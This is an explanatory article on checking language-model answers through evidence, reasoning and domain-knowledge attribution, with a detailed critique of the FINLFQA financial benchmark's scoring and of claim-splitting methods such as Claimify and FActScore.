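# Checking evidence, reasoning steps and domain knowledge separately in language-model answers

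## What attribution is, and why a supporting passage can be too little

In research on language models, attribution means information that a system gives with a statement so that a reader can check it. The most familiar kind is a citation, a number or link after a sentence that points to its source. A citation gives readers a place to start checking, which is useful because language models write false statements (hallucinations) as fluently as true ones.

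Most answers with citations come from retrieval-augmented generation. A search component uses the user's question to fetch passages from a collection of documents. The model then uses the question and passages to write an answer with citations. If a user asks for a company's revenue last year, the system fetches the income statement and gives the figure with a citation to the page.

The usual test of whether a passage supports a sentence is entailment. A passage entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the sentence. "Revenue rose from 80 to 100" entails "revenue rose", but it does not entail "revenue rose because prices did". Some researchers train models to decide whether one text entails another. Others use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. For example, it might read a balance sheet and rate from 1 to 5 how well the sheet supports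 a sentence about debt. In the literature that *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) reviews, most automatic checking uses entailment models or LLM judges.

Scores for this kind of work are mostly precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of a system's output that is correct, recall is the share of the required output that the system produced, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If an answer needs six passages and cites four, three of which are among the six, then precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6.

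### Attributable to identified sources

Most later work builds on a definition from a Google team, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021). *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* defines a statement *s* as "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies with it a set *P* of parts of some body of documents, and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

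A sentence from a conversation, such as "He was 25 years old", can't be attributed to a source until the reader knows who "he" is and what time is meant. The full definition therefore requires that the sentence be interpretable in its context and that its meaning there can stand alone as a statement. In the running example of Rashkin and colleagues, the sentence becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age at the time, but the definition allows a hearer to work it out from the dates and affirm the statement.

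The test checks whether a source supports a sentence. Its designers deliberately excluded whether the statement is true, and left the quality of sources to other measures. A false statement can therefore pass if its source is also false. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes a warning from the developers of GopherCite, an early model that answered with verbatim quotes, that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". A correct answer can also carry citations that don't support it. The same paper summarises early work on attributed question answering, in which the correlation between correctness and attribution was only 0.45. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) also distinguishes factuality, which is whether a claim is true, from attribution, which is whether the cited evidence entails it.

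A passage can support a sentence and still be the wrong source to cite. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer about Newton's first law that cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the sentence, but a physics textbook would have been a better source, and an entailment check on the cited passage alone cannot detect that.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often search-connected models distort their sources or cite unsuitable ones. They put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums to ten models, downloaded the cited pages where they could, and had an LLM judge grade 761,495 citations. The judge was a small model, GPT-4o-mini, but it agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200. In 30.6% of the citations, the answer distorted its source. In 27.1%, the source was of a type unsuitable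 for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. GPT-5 distorted its source in 42.3% of its citations but chose an unsuitable type in only 8.0%, while a Claude Haiku model distorted its source in 12.3% and chose an unsuitable type in 30.1%. The published shares imply that about 6.6% of citations had both faults, compared with the 8.3% expected if the faults were unrelated. Someone who checks only whether a source supports the answer therefore learns very little about whether the source is suitable.

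### A ratio with every input cited

A supported answer can be wrong because its sources are bad. The harder case is an answer that is wrong even though its sources are all genuine, suitable and correctly reported. The example below uses invented figures for two companies.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term borrowings | 800 | not given |
| Short-term borrowings | 200 | not given |
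| Total liabilities | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| Equity | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Borrowings ÷ equity | 1.0 | unknown |
| Total liabilities ÷ equity | 1.9 | 1.5 |

A user asks which of two companies, A or B, has more debt relative to shareholders' equity. The answer gives A a debt-to-equity ratio of 1.0 and B a ratio of 1.5, citing a balance-sheet line for every input. The arithmetic is correct, since (800 + 200) / 1,000 = 1.0 and 1,500 / 1,000 = 1.5. But A's ratio counts only borrowings, while B's counts everything the company owes, including unpaid bills. Counting everything owed, A's ratio is 1.9, which makes A the more indebted company. Counting only borrowings, A would rank lower only if more than 1,000 of B's 1,500 were borrowings, and the answer doesn't show whether they were.

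A reader who follows the citations finds the numbers where the answer says they are. The reader still lacks two other kinds of information, which the example illustrates. Here, a clause means the smallest part of an answer that someone can check on its own. A passage supports a clause when, read in context, it gives sufficient grounds for that clause.

Evidence attribution is a pointer from a clause to the source passage said to support it. Here, the references to the two balance sheets are the attribution.

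Reasoning attribution is the written-out calculation or inference that leads from the evidence to the clause. For A, it is (800 + 200) / 1,000 = 1.0. If the answer had given only the ratio and a link to the balance sheet, a reader would have had to guess which lines went into the ratio.

Knowledge attribution names the definition, rule or professional concept that the clause relies on. For A's figure it would be "interest-bearing borrowings over equity", and for B's it would be "total liabilities over equity". The mismatch is easy to see when the two are side by side. Without them, only a reader who already knew that analysts compute the ratio in more than one way could find the mismatch from the calculation.

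Long, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the case for asking for all three in *FINLFQA*, a benchmark of long answers to questions about company reports. They argue that existing tests treat attribution only as the retrieval of supporting passages, and that finance needs more for two reasons. Financial texts are dense with numbers, so a trustworthy conclusion often depends on a calculation that appears in no source. The answers also use specialised concepts that a model has to understand before it can use the numbers. This argument is based on what financial questions require. Their experiments compare models and ways of producing attributions, but do not measure whether an auditor catches more errors with three forms of attribution than with one.

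Several of the same researchers had already used nearly the same division in *FinDVer* (2024), a benchmark for checking claims against long financial documents. *FinDVer* drew on a preliminary study with domain experts to find out which situations come up in that work, and settled on three: extracting information, numerical reasoning, and reasoning that needs outside knowledge or regulations.

### Whether everything reduces to evidence

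One could argue that domain knowledge and reasoning steps are also evidence. A definition of the debt-to-equity ratio is itself a passage, in a textbook or on a regulator's website, and a system can retrieve and cite it. A calculation adds nothing to its inputs, since anyone who accepts the 800, the 200, the 1,000 and the formula has already accepted the 1.0. On this view, the answer about A and B is an ordinary failure of support, and the check used too few passages. If we add the definition to *P* and ask the "according to" question again, a careful reader will reject the answer.

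The definition from Rashkin and colleagues seems to support this reading. *P* may have several parts, and a statement may follow from them by arithmetic, as Harrison's age does. In another of their examples, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the full "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The annotator answers a single question about the statement, and the answer depends on the passage, a sum, and the background knowledge that these three films make up the trilogy.

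If we try the proposal on the debt example, it is not obvious which definition the system should retrieve. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) divides total liabilities by shareholder equity, which makes A's ratio 1.9. A valuation page from NYU Stern counts all interest-bearing debt, short-term and long-term, but leaves out accounts payable, which makes the ratio 1.0. That page is about the cost of capital, not this ratio, but Webster University's *Week 4 Debt Utilization Ratios* also gives a version of the debt ratio for analysts who count only interest-bearing debt. These respectable sources each support one of the figures in the answer, so adding both definitions to *P* would make the answer look better documented. But the answer would still be wrong to use one definition for A and the other for B, which neither passage does.

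A defender of the reduction can ask for one more passage to establish that ratios are comparable only when the analyst has computed them in the same way. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* shows where this leads. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, the rule that the conclusion follows from them. The Tortoise then wants another rule to cover that premise as well, and when the narrator returns some months later, the count has reached a thousand and one. Writing down a rule is different from applying it, so however many rules are added, somebody still has to apply one to reach the conclusion.

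The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had terms for the difference, which Verheij (2009) sets out in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*. In Toulmin's example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject. When asked "What have you got to go on?", the speaker offers the datum that Harry was born in Bermuda. When asked "How do you get there?", the speaker needs the warrant that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. If a listener challenges the warrant, the speaker cites the statutes as its backing. Toulmin describes warrants as rules or licences to infer, "instead of additional items of information".

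In Toulmin's terms, the balance-sheet lines are data, the definition as the answer uses it is part of the warrant, and the SEC's page is backing. The objection is right that one can write the warrant out as a premise and get a formally valid argument, as Toulmin allowed. But he denied that this normally works with the backing. "Harry was born in Bermuda" and "there are such-and-such statutes" do not formally entail that Harry is British, and A's balance sheet and a page of the SEC's guide do not entail that 1.0 is the number to set against B's 1.5. Once retrieval has supplied the page, someone must still decide that its rule governs this comparison. *GroundWork* (2026) applies Toulmin's scheme to language-model answers for much the same reason, since separating the parts lets a user accept the evidence and dispute the warrant.

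Studies of errors suggest that, at least for some tasks, even a good evidence check would miss more than a few errors in practice. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested models on questions about credit-card agreements. Of 50 errors, 35 came from applying the wrong formula or contractual rule, and only 7 were slips in calculation. The sample is small, but it is close to a direct test of the claim that a rule is just another passage, because the models had often retrieved the relevant wording correctly and still misapplied it.

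Other tasks fail at different steps. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviews 100 errors on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculation over company reports. Retrieval accounted for 9 and faulty reference answers for 7. The other 84 were failures of reasoning or computation from facts the system had found, though at least one of them, a program that returned a signed difference where convention called for an absolute one, was arguably a gap in knowledge.

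The failures also respond to different remedies. On FinQA again, *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) compared a basic system with one that had a better retriever and wrote its calculations as code for a machine to run. Arithmetic errors fell from 208 to 25, but errors where the evidence lay across several tables or documents went from 76 to 77. This suggests that doing a calculation correctly is a separate problem from finding its inputs.

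The same holds for checkers. A person can check a pointer by reading the passage, and a program can rerun a calculation without seeing any document. Checking a definition requires knowing the alternatives and which of them fits the question, and neither the filing nor the rerun supplies that knowledge. In the human study by Rashkin and colleagues, annotators could flag an item, and so drop it from their ratings, if its source was hard to understand because it required expert knowledge. That was sensible for a study of general text with non-specialist raters, but in finance it would remove many of the items an auditor most needs to see.

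*RGDT-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of decisions governed by written rules. The rules are themselves passages, and a response must draw on the right ones. The benchmark still scores rule use separately from evidence about the case, on the principle that "Evidence cannot replace required rule use, or vice versa."

Evidence can still matter more than reasoning or domain knowledge. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026) covers agents that had to find their own data and build financial indicators from start to finish. Of 300 failures, 87.7% began with a data error, such as a wrong table entry or a mixed-up reporting period. Formula errors came first in 8.6% and calculation errors in 2.6%. The annotators recorded only the first error in each case, so a data error may hide a later formula error. Even so, someone who could run only one check on agents like these should check the evidence. For everyday questions,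 checking the evidence alone comes even closer to being enough. Annotators for Xu and colleagues traced the statements in answers to general questions and attributed 87.0% to retrieved passages, 9.3% to reasoning over earlier statements, and 3.1% to the model's own knowledge. The rest repeated the question. The scheme checks citations only for the first group, which is a fair way to judge citations but leaves the reasoned statements unchecked.

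The boundaries between the three categories are also less clear than their definitions suggest. *FinDeepIndicator* counts a substituted accounting item as a formula error and a wrong table entry as a data error. A's 1.0 could be either, since the model either used a narrow formula or used the right formula with borrowings in place of total liabilities. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable, and some of the contrast between the credit-card results and the agent results may come from how annotators sorted cases like this one. The reply also does not show that the three checks need separate checkers. An accountant does all of them in one sitting, and a strong enough language model might too, provided it checks the definitions as well as whether the numbers are on the page.

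## Asking a model for evidence, code and concepts with each clause

Long and colleagues built FINLFQA to measure how well language models supply three kinds of attribution when a prompt asks for them: evidence (the sources), code (the working) and concepts (the definitions). It holds 1,008 questions about pairs of US companies. Annotators wrote a reference answer to each question, split it into clauses and labelled the clauses with the three kinds of attribution. The published scores for evidence, code and concepts often move in different directions, which gives some support for checking them separately. But part of that movement comes from how the benchmark prompts the models and computes the scores.

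### The record for a clause

For each question, the model receives about 40 paragraphs from the two companies' quarterly reports, with the tables written out as text, and a list of about twenty financial concepts, so it does not have to search for anything. It must answer in numbered clauses and record three things with each clause *t*: the numbers *C* of the paragraphs that support it, a Python program *P* if it involves a calculation, and the entries *K* from the concept list that it relies on. These three parts are the benchmark's versions of evidence, reasoning and knowledge attribution.

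The first question in the development set that Long and colleagues released concerns a bank with the ticker EBC. It asks how sensitive the bank's net interest income was to a rise of two percentage points in interest rates, in March 2024 compared with December 2023. The reference answer opens with a clause that has this record:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Clause | The sensitivity decreased by 0.2% (2.9% and 3.1%) |
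| Evidence | Paragraph 4 of EBC's report |
| Program | A Python function that returns 0.2 |
| Concept | Net interest margin = (interest income − interest expense) ÷ average earning assets |

A clause can also rest on an earlier clause instead of a paragraph. In an answer about two series of Wayfair's convertible notes, the first clause gives a calculated difference in value of $285 million. The second clause cites only the first and describes that difference as a sign of how the market sees the notes.

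Six annotators, most of whom had worked or interned in finance, wrote the questions and answers. Long and colleagues asked them for questions that need a calculation, preferably a comparison between the companies, a change over time or a ratio. Three more people validated the work, and two graduate students, in data science and computer science, turned the calculations into Python. The average answer has 3.4 clauses, 2.9 cited paragraphs, 1.1 programs and 1.2 concepts. The median question has only one concept to find, so a model's concept score on it can only be 0 or 1.

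The design pairs companies with the same industry code so that comparisons make sense. The pairing seems to have been looser in practice, because one published error example compares a cloud-security company (ticker ZS) with an oil company (CVX).

The concept entries are also less detailed than the knowledge attribution needed in the example of companies A and B. The entry for the debt-to-equity ratio is "Total Debt / Total Equity", which leaves open whether total debt includes unpaid bills. An answer could cite that entry for both companies and look consistent even if it counted unpaid bills as debt for only one of them.

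Here a reader can tell from the program, but not from the concept entry, which meaning of debt the model chose. One program in the error analysis by Long and colleagues computes the debt-to-equity ratio for CWT, a water utility, as (1,051,952 + 413,610) / (4,357,905 − 3,129,132), or 1.19. It gets equity by subtracting 3,129,132 from total assets, so it treats that figure as total liabilities. The debt in the numerator is less than that total, so the model used the narrower meaning. Dividing all the liabilities by the same equity would give 2.55.

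### Scoring the evidence and the concepts

The evidence score compares the paragraph numbers that a model cites with those in the reference, using precision, recall and F1. In one published example, GPT-4o cited paragraph 15 for CWT and paragraphs 4, 5, 10 and 11 for AWK, another water utility. The reference lists 14 and 15 for CWT and 3 and 4 for AWK. Two of the five citations match, so precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.44. However, the explanation printed beside the example gives AWK's correct paragraphs as the fourth and fifth. If that is right, the reference numbers for AWK are off by one, three citations match, and F1 rises by half to 0.67.

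Exact matching also accepts only one source, even when another is also good. Quarterly reports often give a figure in a table and repeat it in the discussion below, and a model that cites the discussion gets no credit if the annotator chose the table.

Long and colleagues describe computing the evidence score for each answer as a whole, although the records belong to clauses. This is understandable, because a model's clauses rarely line up one to one with the reference clauses. But a model could then attach CWT's paragraph to the clause about AWK, and AWK's to the clause about CWT, without lowering its score. No score covers the links from one clause to an earlier one. Those links are the only source given for interpretive clauses such as the one about Wayfair's notes, and a reader probably needs the most help with these clauses.

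The benchmark reports only recall for concepts, so a model that listed all twenty entries would score 100%, even though the reference contains an average of only 1.2 of them (6%).

No model seems to have done this, as the better models' recall scores on the test set lie between about 15% and 21%. But those scores are hard to interpret. A model that attached a different random entry to each of 3.4 clauses would name 3.4 of the twenty entries and have an expected recall of 17%, about the same as GPT-4o. The models may have named fewer concepts and chosen them well, but readers can't tell knowledge from guessing from the published figures without precision, or at least a count of the concepts named.

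The reference labels are part of the difficulty. The record for EBC lists net interest margin as the concept, but the clause subtracts one published sensitivity from another and uses no margin. Long and colleagues count nearly the same thing as an error when GPT-4o cites the formula for net profit margin beside a clause that gives only a company's net income and its change from the year before. A model that correctly left net interest margin out of the EBC clause would have a recall of zero on that concept.

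### Scoring the code and the numbers

The code score is the share of generated programs that execute successfully. To pass, a program apparently also has to return a value, because the paper's list of failures includes functions that do their calculation but return nothing, which Python runs without an error.

A program only has to be valid Python to pass, even if it divides the wrong line of the balance sheet by the wrong total. This failure is realistic, since *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) found that frontier models on investment-banking tasks often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs. The reference records store the result of each program, so the evaluation could have compared results, at least where the model and the annotator computed the same quantity. The denominator also includes only the programs that a model wrote, so a calculation left without a program does not affect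 the code score.

A separate score covers the numbers in the answer itself. The scoring program extracts every number from the model's answer and from the reference answer, and computes precision, recall and F1 on the two sets. Two numbers match if they differ by no more than 1%, or if they agree after one is multiplied or divided by 100, 1,000 or 1,000,000.

This leniency makes sense because companies report in thousands or millions, often with the unit only in a table header, and because 0.097 and 9.7% are the same quantity. But as Long and colleagues describe the rule, it also accepts a thousandfold error, such as $3,000 where the reference has $3 million. It rejects a tenfold error, such as $30 million, because 10 is not among the factors. Long and colleagues also read GPT-4o's answers by hand and listed mismatched units from table headers among its errors.

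The 1% tolerance produces a similar conflict. One error found by hand is an answer of 82% where the model's own program returned 81.4. The automatic rule would accept this answer because the difference is 0.7% of the value. On CWT's total assets of $4.36 billion, the tolerance allows an error of $43 million.

The rule compares sets of numbers without checking what each number describes. For a question about capital expenditure, the reference numbers are 609 for AWK and 109.8 for CWT, in millions of dollars. An answer that swapped these would still have perfect precision and recall. The rule can also miss the direction of a change. The reference numbers for the EBC question are 0.2, 2.9 and 3.1, without signs, so an answer that reported an increase of 0.2 instead of a decrease would match all three.

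The score can also be too harsh. For a question about growth in depreciation, the reference has only the two growth rates, 9.3% and 9.7%. If a model gives both rates and the four dollar amounts used to calculate them, its recall is 1 but its precision is 2/6, so its F1 drops to 0.5. This may be one reason GPT-4o's precision for numbers on the test set, 38.5% in the best of its three settings, is so far below its recall of 59.8%.

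### What the LLM judge adds

Older text-similarity measures are of little use for this task. BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations of their words, is 87.7 for GPT-4o's answers and 85.1 for those of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small Meta model that gets most of its answers wrong. Long and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o as an LLM judge. It read the reports, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and gave one to five points each for accuracy, numerical correctness and evidence entailment (whether the reports support everything in the answer). On the resulting scale of 3 to 15, GPT-4o scored 13.5 and Llama-3.2-1B scored 5.5.

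To test the judge, two people with finance backgrounds rated 50 answers by the same criteria. The correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.81 for both accuracy and numerical correctness, but only 0.63 for evidence entailment. Squaring these correlations shows that the judge's scores account for about 65% of the variation in the human scores on the first two criteria and 40% on the third. The judge is therefore weakest at assessing whether a report supports an answer, which is what most citation checking is about. The paper does not give the agreement between the two human raters, so people may also disagree more about this than about whether a number is right.

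The judge's three scores are also very close together, never differing by more than 0.3 points for any model and method on the test set. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, gets 2.9, 2.9 and 3.0. The models might really differ mainly in overall ability, or the judge may form a general impression of an answer and give all three criteria roughly the same mark. In either case, a reader could not tell from these scores that a model cites well but calculates badly.

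Evidence entailment and evidence F1 can disagree about which method is better. When Llama-3.3-70B writes its attributions together with the answer instead of afterwards, its evidence F1 rises from 52.9 to 57.9, but the judge's score for evidence entailment falls from 4.4 to 3.9. The judge looks for support anywhere in the two reports, while the F1 measures whether the model cited the annotators' paragraphs, so a clause can be well supported but badly cited, or the reverse.

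### Writing the record after the answer, with it, or in rounds

Long and colleagues compare three ways of getting a model to produce the record.

In post-hoc generation, the model first writes its answer from the reports and the question. It then receives a second prompt containing that answer, the concept list and an instruction to give the three attributions for each clause. Because the model receives the concept list only after finishing the answer, the attributions may not describe how it reached that answer.

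End-to-end generation uses one prompt. The model sees the concept list from the start and writes each clause together with its attributions.

Iterative refinement starts with a complete response of this kind. The model's programs run in a Python environment, and the same model then reviews the response alongside their output, checking, among other things, whether the numbers in the text match. It revises the response and repeats the process until it has no more corrections or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

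The table gives test-set results for four of the eight models. All scores are percentages except the judge's, which is out of 15.

| Model and method | Evidence F1 | Programs that run | Concept recall | Number F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, post-hoc | 56.5 | 9.4 | 18.1 | 43.4 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o, end-to-end | 55.2 | 26.9 | 16.4 | 41.8 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o, iterative | 55.7 | 28.9 | 16.0 | 41.7 | 13.2 |
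| Llama-3.3-70B, post-hoc | 52.9 | 19.0 | 16.9 | 41.1 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, end-to-end | 57.9 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 39.6 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, iterative | 56.3 | 28.3 | 15.8 | 39.0 | 12.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, post-hoc | 55.3 | 5.2 | 18.9 | 41.9 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, end-to-end | 59.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 40.8 | 12.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, iterative | 58.2 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 41.2 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, post-hoc | 11.8 | 12.9 | 8.4 | 26.9 | 8.8 |
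| Llama-3.2-3B, end-to-end | 13.2 | 21.3 | 8.5 | 20.8 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, iterative | 10.7 | 20.3 | 6.5 | 16.6 | 6.5 |

GPT-4o's programs run almost three times as often when it writes them together with the answer, but its scores for evidence and concepts fall slightly. Averaging the three scores would make this look like a general improvement in attribution, even though only the code improved.

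The two Llama models show that a running program implies little about the answer. End-to-end, the 3-billion-parameter model's code runs about as often as the 70-billion-parameter model's (21.3% against 20.5%), but its F1 for numbers is about half as high and its evidence F1 is less than a quarter as high. Mistral-Small-24B has the best end-to-end evidence and concept scores in the table, but only 13.9% of its programs run.

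Long and colleagues attribute the increase in code that runs to consistency. They argue that in the post-hoc setting, the model has to infer the calculation from an answer it has already written, which leads to mismatches. This may be part of the reason, but the prompts also differ. The post-hoc prompt specifies a function that "takes necessary input values", while the end-to-end prompt specifies only a function that performs the calculation and returns the result. A function that takes inputs fails if the test calls it without any, and this was the most common fault in a sample of 50 failed programs, at 46%. Missing return statements made up 20% and indentation errors 16%.

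A rough calculation shows that the wording could matter a lot. About 91% of GPT-4o's post-hoc programs failed. If 46% of those failures were calls without inputs, they would be 42% of all its post-hoc programs, more than twice the 17.5-point gap between the two methods. The paper does not break down its sample by method, so the true share could be higher or lower. But a model that followed the post-hoc instruction exactly would have written the kind of function that fails, even though a reader could still have checked the arithmetic by supplying the numbers.

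The paper concludes that post-hoc and end-to-end generation perform about equally well, which is fair for GPT-4o but seems a little generous for the other models. Mixtral-8x22B is left out of this comparison because its end-to-end row on the test set nearly repeats the development-set row for Mistral-Small-24B. For all seven remaining models, the judge's score is lower end-to-end, by between 0.2 points (GPT-4o) and 1.4 points (Llama-3.2-3B). The F1 for numbers also falls for six of the seven, but evidence F1 rises for five and the share of programs that run rises for all seven.

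So requiring a model to write code and citations as it answers may make the answer somewhat worse and the record somewhat better. The prompts also differ in other ways. Only the post-hoc prompt tells the model to keep each clause to one concise sentence, which could explain some of the difference in the answers.

### Whether a second look helps

Iterative refinement mostly improves the code. Compared with end-to-end generation, the share of programs that run rises from 20.5% to 28.3% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 13.9% to 20.0% for Mistral-Small-24B, while their other scores barely change or get slightly worse. Long and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback available. A failed program gives the model new information, whereas rereading its own citations or concepts relies on the same judgement that produced the mistake. Even with execution results, fewer than 30% of GPT-4o's programs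 ran.

The researchers then tested feedback from a different model, on the development set.

| Model and source of feedback | Evidence F1 | Programs that run | Concept recall | Number F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 35.1 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 27.0 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, itself | 32.6 | 22.0 | 9.4 | 25.6 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Fino1-8B | 37.2 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 30.9 | 10.0 |
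| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 15.1 | 22.5 | 6.2 | 19.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, itself | 10.0 | 22.5 | 5.0 | 18.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.3-70B | 17.0 | 19.9 | 6.0 | 22.9 | 8.0 |

Fino1-8B has the same size and architecture as Llama-3.1-8B, but its developers trained it further on financial problems with reinforcement learning. Its feedback improved every score in the table, which Long and colleagues take as evidence for the value of financial expertise. That is plausible, but the training could also have improved Fino1's general reasoning, and the experiment didn't include a reviewer of the same size with similar training in another subject. Concept recall, where one would expect financial expertise to matter most, rose only 0.4 points over no feedback. The models also ran at a temperature of 1.0, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs, and the paper reports no margins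 of error. The 3.9-point gain in the F1 for numbers is therefore more convincing than the smaller gains.

Two rows for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, appear to be mislabelled in the published comparison. The row labelled end-to-end has the same figures as the model's post-hoc results in the main development-set table, and the row labelled self-feedback has the same figures as its end-to-end results. With the printed labels, feedback from Llama-3.3-70B seems to lower the F1 for numbers from 11.7 to 5.1 and the judge's score from 5.6 to 4.4. Measured against the end-to-end results in the main table, the drops are much smaller, from 6.6 to 5.1 and from 4.5 to 4.4. The paper's conclusion that this model is too weak to benefit from feedback still holds. Feedback from the larger model did better than the model's actual self-feedback, which left it with an F1 for numbers of 2.3.

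### Errors in the answers and in the references

The researchers also read 150 of GPT-4o's development-set outputs, 50 from each method, and sorted the errors.

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing, redundant or invalid evidence | 25% |
| Code that does not execute | 22% |
| Wrong numbers extracted, wrong units or wrong calculations | 20% |
| Concepts cited wrongly or not at all | 15% |
| Wrong dates, mixed-up companies, faulty reasoning, poor fluency | 12% |
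| Other, such as overlong or empty answers | 6% |

No single kind of attribution accounts for most of the errors, which is consistent with the case for asking for all three. But the error categories do not correspond exactly to the three checks. The 20% for numbers covers both copying the wrong figure, which a reader would catch by checking the source, and miscalculating from the right figures, which checking the source would not reveal. The 12% covers both confusing two companies and writing badly.

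It is also hard to tell from the shares how often each kind of error occurs. Between 70% and 91% of GPT-4o's programs failed on this development set, depending on the method, yet failed code makes up only 22% of the errors. Either the annotators found several other errors in the typical answer, or they recorded one main error per answer.

Some of the reference answers contain errors. One released answer puts CWT's return on assets at 182.81%, in a sentence that is hard to parse. Return on assets is net income divided by total assets, so with assets of $4.36 billion the company would have needed net income of about $8 billion. A model that calculated the correct figure would lose credit.

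Another reference answer compares the debt-to-equity ratios of AWK and CWT. For AWK it gives 0.78, which is the ratio of the company's Indiana subsidiary. For CWT it gives no calculation, only the claim that "implied high liabilities relative to equity" suggest a ratio that may be above 1. This is very close to the mistake in the invented example of companies A and B, where one company's debt is compared with the other's liabilities. In this case an annotator wrote the answer and a validator accepted it.

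A few records can't show how common such faults are, but they are a reason to give little weight to a one- or two-point difference between models on FINLFQA.

The absolute scores are also old. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and the newest of the eight models from about January 2025, and there appear to be no published results for later models on the benchmark. Current models routinely write working code, so the execution rates in particular are unlikely to describe them. Newer systems still sometimes give correct answers that can't be fully checked. *FinFIRST* (2026) tested 15 search-agent configurations, including Claude Opus 5, and found that 17.48% of the attempts that reached the correct answer lacked a complete chain of verifiable evidence.

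## Splitting an answer into clauses and deciding what each one needs

FINLFQA makes the model write a record for each clause, but most answers are ordinary paragraphs with a few citations. To audit such an answer, an auditor first has to split it into clauses, restore the context each clause has lost, remove the clauses that make no checkable statement, and work out which attributions each remaining clause needs.

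### From prose to clauses

Researchers usually give this work to a language model. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method called Claimify. An ordinary program first splits the answer into sentences. A language model then reads each sentence with the user's question and the surrounding text, removes anything that can't be verified, and checks what remains for ambiguity. For example, a sentence saying that two companies made progress in renewable energy and farming could mean that both companies worked in both fields, or that each worked in one. If the context shows which meaning is intended, the model rewrites the sentence to make it clear; otherwise, Claimify discards it. Finally, the model breaks the sentence into claims that can stand alone, adding words from the context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity]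 has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Discarding ambiguous sentences makes sense for automatic fact-checking, but an auditor would do better to keep them and mark them as unclear, because the answer's readers face the same ambiguity. The brackets are worth copying because they mark the words the splitter added. In a financial answer, "It rose to 4.1 in the second quarter" might become "[Company A's revenue] rose to 4.1 [billion dollars] in the second quarter [of 2025]". If the unit should have been millions, the auditor can see from the brackets that the splitter introduced the mistake.

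A claim can look complete and still lack context that matters. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. A checker given only the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes regulating AI and mark the claim false. Their test therefore compares the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version that has all its context restored. Across four splitting methods and two search engines, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. The searches for each version were separate, so some of the differences may be noise.

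Hand checks of recent splitters have mostly found few problems. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check of 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 could not stand alone, and the splitter had missed three others. *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of 120 segments from veterinary answers, and correcting them by hand made little difference to the scores. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a splitter can also change a false statement into a true one while rewriting it. This fault is harder to notice, and it lets the piece pass even though the answer was wrong.

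### How small the pieces should be

This work follows the approach of FActScore, a 2023 measure for biographies written by language models. FActScore breaks each sentence into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and the score is the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. The sentence as a whole is false, but splitting it into four claims separates the two true ones, that he was a mathematician and a philosopher, from the two false ones, that he was French and a food critic.

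The score depends on the splitter as well as the text. Wanner and colleagues ran several splitters on the same biographies and got different FActScores. The average number of pieces that were faithful to a biography ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, depending on the splitter. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California and New York splits into one claim for each state, but one could keep going to "California exists". On the same collection of Microsoft Copilot answers, their four methods produced between 7,420 and 27,717 claims.

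Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) show in *MedScore* how much the way an answer is split can matter. They split 300 answers to medical questions using three different methods and asked GPT-4o whether each piece was true.

| Splitting method | Pieces per answer | Answers with no pieces | Average share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0 | 32% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0 | 70% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 44 | 82% |

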